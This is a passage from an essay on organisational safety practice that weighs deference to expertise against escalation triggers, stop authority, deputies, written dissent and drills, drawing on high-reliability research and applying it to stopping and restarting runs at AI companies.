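Research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, seems to favour leaving more to experts. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2001) lists "deference to expertise" among five habits these organisations share. When something odd happens, decisions move to the person who knows most about it, whatever their rank. A rule that sends every alert up to an executive does the opposite, and may replace an engineer's good decision with a poor one by someone who has not read a log recently.

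This is a serious objection to escalation for its own sake, but a weaker one to the other procedures, because the organisations in this research have many rules. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, describe how aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres switch between three ways of working. In quiet periods, people follow the hierarchy. When work speeds up, they defer to whoever has the relevant skill. In particular kinds of emergency, they follow a well-rehearsed plan with roles assigned in advance. Deference to expertise works there partly because so many people have the expertise, and because the crew has already agreed what to do when there's no time to discuss it.

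The research has a selection problem, since it mostly covers organisations that already had good records. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) examined the history of American nuclear weapons, whose safety record appeared excellent, and found a long series of near misses that the military had played down or failed to learn from.

The procedures differ in how much they leave the expert to do:

| Remedy | Steps it mainly repairs | Main cost | Evidence | What changes for the expert |
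|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a time limit | Judging, deciding | False alarms and needless halts | Long use in nuclear power; ambulance services gamed theirs | She loses the discretion to carry on, but still helps write and interpret the rule |
| Single incident lead | Routing | Training several people for the role | Case studies of firefighting | She leads or advises, depending on who is on duty |
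| Named deputy | Routing, deciding | Senior time and shared access | Little direct testing | She keeps her powers, and someone else can use them |
| Stop authority | Deciding, carrying out | Some mistaken stops | Works on carriers; failed on Deepwater Horizon | Others can stop work without her |
| Written dissent | Reporting, deciding | A little time, some legal exposure | Mostly NASA's experience | Her advice survives being overruled |
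| Technical authority | Deciding | Slower decisions, scarce staff | Good submarine record, mixed history at NASA | She gains power and leaves the project |
| Internal audit | Any step, afterwards | Skilled auditors with wide access | Correlational | Someone checks her work |
| Drills | Routing, carrying out | Lost working time | Strong result in one hospital | Her colleagues practise without her |

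Deputies, written dissent and drills remove a single point of failure without reducing the expert's power. They are also among the remedies that need the fewest resources, so it is odd that companies willing to use a fifth of their monitored computing for surveillance have published so little about them. Making the expert a technical authority gives her more power, but the company may then need a second authority to avoid depending on her even more.

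Triggers and stop authority mainly limit a technical leader's power to continue a run, because a rule or a junior colleague can stop it against her judgement. She can still stop a run that no rule covers. Her judgement is most valuable when the company decides whether to restart. In July 2026 OpenAI did much better at taking its server offline than at deciding when to resume the tests. A company could let almost anyone stop a run but require two people who understand the evidence, at least one from outside the project, to sign off on restarting it.
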